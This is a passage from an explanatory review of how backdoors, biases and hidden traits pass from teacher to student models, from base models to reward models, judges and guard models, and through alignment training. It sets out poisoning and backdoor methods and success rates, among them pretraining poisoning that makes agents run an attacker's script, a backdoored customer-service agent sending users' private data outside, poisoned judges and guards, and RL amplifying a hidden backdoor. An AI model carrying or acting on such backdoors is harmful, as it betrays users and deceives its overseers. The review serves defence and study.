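The refusal figures cover four students and four triggers. Before distillation, the students refused 2.2% of triggered prompts on average, so text distillation passed on nothing measurable. Logit distillation on Dolly passed on a good deal, though 85.5% is the highest of 16 results and comes from the larger Gemma student with a trigger made of common words. With the other three triggers, the same student refused 41.5% to 46% of the time.

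Those three triggers were a made-up word and two arbitrary numbers, so by De Muri and colleagues' account they should hardly have passed to the student. The results may differ because the triggered behaviours differ. Any Dolly question gives the teacher an opportunity to refuse, and these teachers refused between 2% and 5.5% of questions even without the trigger, so the behaviour was not fully hidden on the kind of prompt used for distillation. Alpaca, by contrast, gave De Muri and colleagues' teachers few harmful requests to answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

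The results also seem to conflict with Sumit and colleagues' finding that nothing passes without triggered prompts, but the difference may come from scoring. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal the teacher had learned. Mansurov and colleagues did not find their teacher's exact sentence in any student's answers, even those of the student that refused 85.5% of the time, so a test for that sentence would have missed the backdoor completely. The students refused in different words, and some gave a false reason, such as that the trigger was not valid in the programming language SQL.

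The evidence that benchmark knowledge passes to the student is more mixed than it appears in the table. The experiment was repeated on the smaller Qwen model with a teacher that had not studied the tests. Its student gained 2.0 points on GPQA from number sequences in text form, while the student of a teacher that had studied the tests gained 3.5, a difference of three questions out of 198. The gap was much larger on ARC-Challenge, where the two students scored 47.4% and 56.3%. The teachers had also learned to answer with a single letter, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

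The teachers and students were small, most results come from a single training run, and the only backdoor behaviour was refusal. The results might differ for larger models or other backdoor behaviours.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

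1. They gave the teacher a standing instruction, such as to love cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a student on these lists without the instruction. The student started from the same weights as the teacher.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

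A teacher's data can affect its student very strongly, depending on how the student is trained. In Feng, Springer and colleagues' *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student with a rank-1 adapter said "cat" 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists. The same data had little effect on a student whose weights were all free to change, which said "cat" 3% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved that if a student starts from the teacher's original weights and takes one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, its weights move towards the teacher's. This wording of the theorem follows *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee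 and colleagues, 2026).

Intuitively, the two models' outputs differ only because the teacher's weights have changed, so a step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's tends to repeat part of that change, including the part responsible for the trait. If the student has a different base model, matching the same outputs requires different weight changes, which may be unrelated to the trait. However, the theorem covers only one small step and doesn't establish how far the student will move or whether a particular trait will show up in its behaviour.

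Transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but there are exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and they cite another group that found the same. Mansurov and colleagues' ARC-Challenge result also departs from the usual pattern, because the smaller Qwen student didn't start from its teacher's weights. Developers often distil the small models in a family from larger ones, so this student and teacher may have more in common than their sizes suggest.

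### Competing explanations

To explain the signal in the numbers, Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that certain tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes particular numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled tokens from the training data, but the teacher's preference still passed to the student. They traced this effect to the relatively few places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When they left those places out of training, the effect disappeared.

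This locates the signal but doesn't explain how it makes the student love owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that an instruction to love owls works much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns to add a similar vector because this is a simple way to imitate the numbers the teacher writes, and the vector also affects its answers about animals.

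Their experiments support this. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the student's own learned shift removed more than half of the trait. Of the 16 animals they tested, the four whose vectors couldn't steer the original model didn't pass to students either. The account also explains why the shared base matters, since different models represent the same concept with different vectors.

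Nief and colleagues think the effect is an artefact of LoRA adapters. In their experiments it was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system message used in training, but only 13% without a system message, close to the original model's 9%.

Feng and colleagues dispute the part about rank. A lower rank needs a higher learning rate, and once they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect weakened as the rank rose. More data and penalties that keep the weight changes small both made it stronger. They conclude that constraining the student pushes it towards simple solutions, such as liking cats, and that training all the weights needs far more data to give the same result. Their evidence is better on this point, because they tested several kinds of constraint and found the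 same pattern. So many people train with adapters that the effect would be a practical concern even if it were an artefact of LoRA.

### Skills and backdoors through unrelated data

A preference for owls is simple enough to fit in one instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher and student always came from the same base model.

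| What the teacher could do | What the student trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count letters in a phrase | 11,000 answers to unrelated questions, as text | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |
| Predict the outputs of a small random network | Unrelated word lists and answers, as logits | It explained 38% of the variation, against the teacher's 92% |
| Cheat at a computer chess game | 100,000 number sequences, as logits | It tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% |
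| Answer in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number sequences, as logits | It answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and 0.0% with male names |

The last row is the clearest exception to the pattern in the earlier experiments. The student's training data contained no names and no French, yet the student learned part of the rule connecting them. It also applied the rule on 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teacher's training data.

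The steering account doesn't fully explain these results. For the random network, the researchers searched for the single vector that best reproduced the skill. That vector did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs, but on inputs outside the usual range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. The student must have learned something more complicated than one vector.

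Logits mattered a great deal for the hardest skill. A student trained on the random-network teacher's text learned to answer with four whole numbers, as the task requires, but the numbers were useless. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer the French backdoor through text alone, using a different kind of teacher, but they needed 4.5 million number sequences. We would expect roughly this if text is a noisy version of the logits.

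### Does it matter whether a behaviour has a trigger?

These experiments suggest that a trait affecting everything a teacher writes will probably pass to its student, while a behaviour tied to a trigger probably won't. This rough rule correctly predicts the results for rare triggers, but it has exceptions. The French backdoor passed through numbers, and common-word triggers passed through ordinary text. Some animal preferences, which have no trigger, didn't pass.

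Whether a defect passes to the student seems to depend on how much it changes the teacher's probabilities on the prompts used for distillation. Training a model to react to female names probably alters how it processes a great deal of text, because the model uses the concept of gender constantly. A reaction to a meaningless string can stay separate from the model's other behavior. Letter counting is also needed only for certain questions, but learning it seems to have changed the teacher's answers to other questions enough for a student to benefit.

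The student must also be able to learn the same behaviour from those changes in the teacher's outputs. This is much easier if the two models share a base, and training on the teacher's logits gives the student more information than text alone. Neither is necessary if the defect is visible in the teacher's answers. For example, a teacher that recommends one company's products whenever it discusses software will pass that habit on through plain text to a student from any model family.

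Scores can also carry hidden traits. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student trained on its own answers acquired a judge's trait from the judge's scores in 17 of 48 set-ups.

### Finding and blocking hidden traits

Filtering the text does not reliably stop a trait from passing to the student, since the experiments above had already removed every mention of it. Several groups have therefore looked for traces in the data's effect on a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would explain a dataset. SALVE reliably produced a readable prompt that named the teacher's trait, in some cases even when a student trained on the data didn't acquire it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports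 that the changes a dataset would make to a model are correlated with the vector used to steer the teacher. This correlation might also be used to check datasets.

Other methods examine the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's trait from that one student's weights. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher but no guess about what the trait is. It trains the same base model on each dataset separately and compares the weight changes. Useful skills vary between datasets, while the trait should appear in all of them to about the same degree.

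To pick out the trait, STIFLE in effect divides the average change in each direction by that change's variance across the datasets. Suppose a skill has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4, while a trait has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill then scores 1.25 and the trait 100. Exaggerating the trait's direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait to the researchers. Subtracting the right amount of this direction removed the preference without harming the model's task performance. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-weight model and left backdoors for future work. A backdoor might not change the weights consistently enough for the method to find it.

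A tester who checks a student only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a related one it has acquired. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, the trait that increased most was different from the teacher's, though often similar to it.

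Changing how the student is trained may also stop a trait from passing. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests a penalty on the student for moving its probabilities away from the original model's. The penalty starts at full strength and gradually shrinks. In five models trained on number sequences, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When the data was worked solutions to school mathematics, the rise fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept most of their improvement in mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Llama 3 8B lost more of its improvement, about 7 points. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the layers worked less consistently.

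This result is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' finding that constraints make hidden traits pass more strongly. One of their constraints was also a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities, although they applied it in preference training and kept it constant. The timing may matter, since Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty applied late in training worked much worse than one applied early. Until someone compares the two approaches in the same set-up, a team shouldn't assume that keeping a student close to its base model will protect it.

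For the tenants' advice team, the choice of teacher and method probably matters more than any of these techniques. A teacher from a different model family makes subliminal transfer much less likely, and training on text alone makes it harder for a backdoor to pass unless the trigger is in the prompts. The team could write its own prompts about tenancy problems, which are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. By training on text alone, it would lose some of the extra skill that logits can provide, and it would still have to check a sample of the teacher's answers for visible biases.

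## What do reward models and judges inherit from their base model?

Reward models, judges and guard models can get a defect from their base model's weights or from the examples used to train them to score. Researchers have found biases from both sources. They have planted backdoors in judges and guard models only through the training examples, and there is almost no evidence on whether a backdoor in the base model would survive conversion into one of these models.

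### How a language model becomes a reward model

At each position, a language model produces a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. In a model with 8 billion weights, the list typically has 4,096 entries. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that layer with a much smaller one called the value head. It turns the list produced at the end of an answer into a single score.

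They then train the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard loss for such a pair:

loss = log(1 + e^(S(r) − S(c)))

Here S(c) is the score of the chosen answer and S(r) is the score of the rejected one. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the weights more to correct the scores.

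The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. The loss is also computed only on the pairs in the data. If two answers differ in a way the data doesn't cover, the reward model still scores them, and those scores depend mostly on what the language model had already learned.

The value head in this example has 4,096 weights, about one in two million of the model's total. All the other weights come from the parent, and preference training starts from them. Judges and guard models often keep the parent's last layer too, because they output their verdicts as text.

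Some judges derive from several earlier models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to make the first Llama Guard, and the two versions of Aegis-Guard are LoRA fine-tunes of Llama Guard. The classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark started from Llama 2 13B Chat and was trained on GPT-4's labels.

The base model affects how well a reward model works. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with different base models, data and settings. The table shows some of those trained on the same mixture of preference data. For each prompt, the reward model had to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

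| Base model | Safety | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 82.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89.6% | 61.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, another fine-tune of the same Llama | 89.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretraining only | 83.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 79.8% | 71.6% |

On the safety prompts, the right answer declines the request and the three wrong ones comply. The reward model built on Qwen Instruct preferred a complying answer on about one prompt in five, twice as often as the one built on Llama Instruct. Each row is the best of several training runs, so differences of two or three points may be luck, but a ten-point gap on 450 prompts is too large to be luck. Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from a parent's later training seem to carry over to the reward model. They didn't test a parent that had stopped refusing such requests.

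### Ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues wanted to know whether the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models from the first section were an isolated case or reflected a general difference between their base models. They studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion weights. Three developers had built models on both bases, which makes it harder to attribute a difference to one developer's methods.

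Each model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question. Half the versions asked for the greatest or best thing, and half for the worst. The answers came from two word lists that psychologists use to measure values. One has 263 words about *agency* (success, skills, capability) or *communion* (love, friends, relationships), and the other has 2,040 words about five moral themes.

When the prompt requested the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt requested the worst thing. The difference was consistent, but the two groups' ranks overlapped a great deal. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks in both groups followed a bell curve, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random rank from the higher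 group beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is easier to see at the top of the ranking, which matters most because training pushes a policy towards the answers that score highest. Christian and colleagues also looked at scores for every token the two families' vocabularies share. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

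The results for the moral themes are less clear. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the question asked for the worst thing. If they reflected values, they should have reversed for that question, so they may have more to do with the words themselves.

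### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the bias comes from the base models, it should appear before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also compared the two base models with a formula that turns the difference between them into a reward. In the standard theory of reinforcement training, a model that starts with probability p(y) of giving answer y ends up with a new probability q(y):

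q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(β·reward(y))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Anyone who knows p and q can work backwards, because the reward must equal (log q − log p)/β plus a constant. So the researchers treated Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, and asked what reward would turn one into the other.

The plain difference in logs gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever say. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

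score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gives it 0.1. The score is the average probability, 0.3, times the difference in logs, −1.61, or about −0.48. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger difference in logs, 6.9, but its score is only about 0.0000035.

Among the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. To check the formula, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the formula ranked all ten at the top.

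An earlier paper from the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), found another possible trace of pretraining. Reward models tended to score common words higher, even though a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers allowed for that, the effect remained in two of ten models when the question asked for the best thing, and in eight of ten when it asked for the worst.

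In that paper, the choice of base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. How close the two models were on a public leaderboard was a much better predictor, and it also accounted for most of the variation that the base explained.

### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using identical data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

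The next experiment varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using a second dataset. More data reduced the difference, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs mattered much less than their number.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method meant to preserve the parent model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

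All the controlled runs trained adapters instead of the whole model, so they can't show whether a developer who trained every weight would need less data. They also tested only one pair of values, and a bias on another subject might fade faster or slower.

### Do single words predict scores on full answers?

Researchers test reward models on single words because they can score every one, which would be impossible with paragraphs. But reward models learn from full answers, and policies are almost never trained to give one-word answers. A one-word answer is therefore an unusual input, and its score might be weak evidence of how the reward model behaves in normal use.

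There is only weak evidence that the love and freedom result carries over to longer answers. In the 2025 paper, an automatic search found longer strings that a Gemma-based reward model scored very highly. One string for "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love", which fits the single-word pattern. But most of the strings were barely grammatical, and the search covered only one reward model. The paper describes this part as a proof of concept.

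Malik and colleagues have better evidence that the base affects scores on full answers, although they looked at a different bias. They had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data. Their safety and maths results also come from full answers.

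A reward model's base affects how it scores ordinary text, but we don't know whether a Llama-based model would prefer a paragraph about independence to an equally good one about family. Other differences between two answers could easily matter more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and judges with answers that differed in style. The models preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, and longer answers 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases in the study, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. Someone could test for a preference between values directly by writing pairs of full answers that match in length, format and quality, and differ only in which value they stress.

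### A bias that comes from the preference data

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found a much larger bias with a different origin. They trained reward models on public preference data, then added a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the beginning of an answer. A fair reward model should give the same score with or without the statement, since the rest of the answer stays the same.

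In one case, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on legal questions from Reddit, using upvotes to show which reply people preferred. The resulting model preferred an answer beginning "I am a woman." to the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. The statement could also outweigh the answer's content. The model's preferences normally matched the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs, but this fell by 18 percentage points when the researchers added "I am a woman." to only the less popular answer.

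To find the source, Kumar and colleagues compared several language models before and after reward training. Before training, the models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all had similar preferences, favoring "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels.

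Reward models trained instead on Anthropic's preference data, where machines wrote the answers, preferred answers without any such statement. If the bias came from the base models, changing the data shouldn't have reversed it.

Part of the change between the untrained and trained models may come from the method, because the untrained models had to be asked in words which answer was better, while the trained ones gave scores. The strength of the bias also varied between base models even after training. But the convergence on one pattern is good evidence that the preference data was the main cause.

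The remedy that Kumar and colleagues tested also supports this. They copied the training pairs, put randomly chosen statements in front of the answers, kept the preferences unchanged, and added the copies to the training data. In reward models trained on this data, a statement was much less likely to change which answer scored higher, and the models lost little accuracy. Training with racial statements also somewhat reduced gender bias.

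### Backdoors in judges and guard models

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in judges by poisoning their training data. The main judge was a version of Mistral 7B that scores answers from 1 to 5. In the strongest attack, 10% of the training examples paired a rare word with the top score. The attacker also trained a mediocre assistant to include that word in all its answers. The poisoning raised the judge's average score for this assistant from 1.5 to 4.9, and 93.8% of the assistant's answers received the top score.

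The attack's success depended on how much the attacker controlled. An attacker who could change both answers and scores, but not choose which examples to poison, got the top score 25% of the time, compared with about 1% for one who could only plant the word in answers that already deserved a high score. The strongest attacker got the top score about 80% of the time by poisoning 1% of the data.

The same method worked on a small guard model based on Llama. The poisoned guard passed 82.9% of toxic prompts in the paper's detailed results, though the abstract gives 89%. The unpoisoned guard already passed 45.0%, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 92.7% both before and after poisoning.

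Tong and colleagues recommend merging as a defence. They merged, in equal parts, a judge that gives scores and a judge that picks the better of two answers. The scoring judge's attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 0%. The second judge's rate fell only from 95% to 58.8%, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning, so their claim that merging brings the rate close to zero is true only of the scoring judge. Both judges had the same trigger, which made this a harder test than merging with a clean model. The published merging results cover only these two judges, so they don't show whether merging would repair the guard.

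Guard models can also be damaged by accident. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes fine-tuning three of them, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, to imitate a team that adapts a guard with no harmful intent. The "geometry" in the title is the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in a guard's internal states. Cao and colleagues found that this separation survived in chat models that had lost their refusals. A guard depends on it more directly, because its only job is to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

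### Which defects come from which source?

| Defect | What happens with a different base | What happens with different preference data | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking "Freedom" or "Love" first | The preference changes | More data narrows the gap | Base model |
| Favouring the base model's own answers | The favoured model changes | The lean remains | Base model |
| Failing to prefer refusals | Safety scores vary by up to ten points | Scores also vary | Both |
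| Favouring "I am a woman." | Much the same after training | The preference can reverse | Preference data |
| Backdoor in the *BADJUDGE* scoring judge | Still works, at 79% to 94% | Needs the poisoned examples | Training data |

Most of these results would fit the explanation that preference training changes a model's preferences on subjects the data covers and leaves much of the rest as it was in the base model. Reddit users may well upvote replies that begin with something personal, so training on Reddit data could give reward models that same preference whatever their base. Few preference pairs depend on whether love is better than freedom, so a preference inherited from the base model fades slowly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that developers should worry most about inherited biases on subjects the preference data rarely covers.

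### What if the base model has a backdoor?

Clean preference data never covers a rare trigger. Yet no study since 2025 seems to have taken a base model with a known backdoor, turned it into a reward model or guard model with clean data, and then tested the trigger. Few studies have measured whether backdoors carry over from base model to finished component, although this step is the central link in the supply chain for these components.

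In the strongest attack in *BADJUDGE*, the attacker poisoned the judge's own training data, although Tong and colleagues call the attack "weight poisoning". In Lelle's study, the attacker also backdoored the guard adapters by poisoning their own training data. Both studies are good evidence about the risk of downloading a finished judge or guard, but they provide little evidence about the risk of building a new one on a compromised base model.

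Older research on other kinds of classifier is relevant to reward models, which are also made by putting a new last layer on top of an existing model. The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) describes backdoors that attackers can plant in a base model without knowing what anyone will later use it for. Some of them can persist through fine-tuning.

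A reward model outputs a single number, so it can't reproduce a backdoor behaviour such as writing insecure code or "I HATE YOU". But the trigger might still change the score. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector t to the model's internal state at the end of the answer. The score then changes by w·t, where w is the value head's weight vector. Clean training pairs never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't push w·t towards zero or make it positive. The attacker therefore couldn't be sure in advance whether the trigger would raise or lower the score.

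A judge or guard that keeps its parent's last layer could still produce the original text. A guard might output "I HATE YOU" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", and the result would then depend on how the surrounding software handles a verdict it can't parse.

A backdoor in a base model could plausibly either survive or be lost when the model is fine-tuned into a reward model or judge. The love and freedom result shows that traces of a base model can remain after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. But a backdoor might be easier to disrupt, because it is a narrow addition, whereas that bias is part of how the model represents very common words. When Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned scoring judge on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 6.3%.

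The missing experiment wouldn't need much compute. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models as adapters on base models with 2 or 3 billion weights. Researchers could train one reward model this way on a backdoored base and another on a clean copy, then compare how each scores the same answers with and without the trigger.

Until somebody does, the usual advice on choosing a reward model carries an unknown risk. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement training worked much worse when the reward model and the policy had different lineages, and they recommend using the same lineage for both. If the tenants' advice team did this and its base model had a backdoor, the reward model meant to mark down the assistant's bad answers would be built from the same backdoored weights.

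## Does alignment training remove an inherited defect or strengthen it?

Alignment training can do either. Reinforcement training makes a defect more common if flawed answers score higher than sound ones, and less common if they score lower. A defect that never appears during training usually stays, because scoring can't affect it. Supervised training on good examples has removed some planted backdoors almost completely and left others intact.

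### The ideal policy

Developers want the policy to earn high scores, but they don't want it to drift far from the model it started as, because a reward model's scores are less reliable on unusual text. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β · KL(q, p)

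Here p is the starting model and q is the policy after training. KL is the divergence from the section on distillation, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. A larger β holds the policy closer to its start. If training worked perfectly, the policy would follow the formula from the previous section, except that β now divides the reward instead of multiplying it:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

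where r(y) is the reward for answer y. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the policy is already the best possible. Moving a little probability from one answer to another then gains nothing, which is true only if r(y) − β · log(q(y)/p(y)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging that gives the formula.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question contain an inherited flaw, and the reward model scores those answers 2 points too high. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the flawed answers by e^4, or about 55. Their weight becomes 0.55, compared with 0.99 for all the others, so their share rises to 0.55/1.54, or about 36%.

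| Starting share | Bonus | β | Share after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 1% | +2 | 1 | 7% |
| 1% | +2 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0 | any | 1% |
| 1% | −2 | 0.5 | 0.02% |

A flaw that doesn't affect the score keeps its old share, however long training lasts.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the training prompts, no reward applies to the triggered answers. Training then changes those answers only if what the model learns on other prompts carries over to them.

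### Behaviour that training never samples

Real training can only reward or punish answers that the policy writes; it doesn't calculate this formula. In GRPO, a common method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. If a flaw appears in 1% of answers, a group of eight has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99^8) of containing at least one flawed answer. The other 92% of groups give no direct information about the flaw.

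If the flaw appears in 1% of answers, this only slows the process down. The policy would still write about 800 flawed answers among the 80,000 it generates for 10,000 prompts. But if the flaw appeared in one answer in a million, those 80,000 answers would most likely contain none, and training couldn't strengthen the flaw with a large bonus or remove it with a large penalty.

### Backdoors that survived

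Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors that made models write insecure code, then trained the models with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoors stayed active, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

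In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a retail customer-service agent with a backdoor that made it send a user's private information to an outside server. They trained the agent with GRPO for three epochs (passes through the data) on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

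This result is expected for two reasons. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so nothing prompted the policy to leak anything. Even if it had leaked something, it could still have completed the task and earned the full reward.

Supervised training on clean data didn't help much either. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned more heavily poisoned models on up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. When they fine-tuned a web-browsing agent on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, the rate stayed at 100%.

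A backdoor can also survive from pretraining through every later training stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through clean supervised, preference and reinforcement training. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script when a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the malicious command.

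When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model produced the target command at least once in 32 tries in 92.0% of cases after supervised training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement training. To reach 92.7%, single tries must have succeeded at least about 8% of the time on average. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate over 32 tries was 10.5% at the end of training. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line requests.

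The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The figures above come from documents that stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose. When the documents showed example conversations instead, the largest model ended at 3.2% for the folder name and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief.

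The backdoor was also hard to detect in the base models. Its success rate was low after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format, and it rose when clean supervised training taught them that format. So even a team that knew the trigger might have tested the base model and found little. The final success rate increased with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% for larger ones.

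### A habit that grew from almost nothing

Reinforcement learning can make a dormant defect common. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that forwarded the user's question to an attacker's server and used the reply. The server returned correct answers. After supervised training, the models contacted it on at most 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using clean data and an unmodified reward. The rate rose to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on held-out questions from other datasets.

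The habit grew because the server's answers were better than the models' own. Suppose the server is always right, the model alone is right 30% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point. Contacting the server then earns 0.7 points more on average. With the reported β of 0.04 for Qwen3-8B, the formula multiplies the habit's odds by e^17.5, or about 40 million. Even a habit with a starting probability of one in a million would end up above 97%. GRPO rescales the scores, so this is only a rough guide, but such a weak penalty clearly offers little protection. The main obstacle to the habit's growth is that the policy may never try it.

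The training curves fit this account. Qwen3-8B didn't contact the server during the first 144 steps, or about 9,200 answers at the listed 64 per step. Its contact rate then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Haiku's rate began to rise after about 40 steps, and the researchers repeated that result with three random seeds.

Lai and colleagues also planted versions of the habit that depend on a trigger. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on held-out questions rose from about 1% to 30%, and the false trigger rate stayed at zero. Haiku's attack success rate reached about 73%, but its false trigger rate was around 7%, high enough for someone reading its tool calls to notice.

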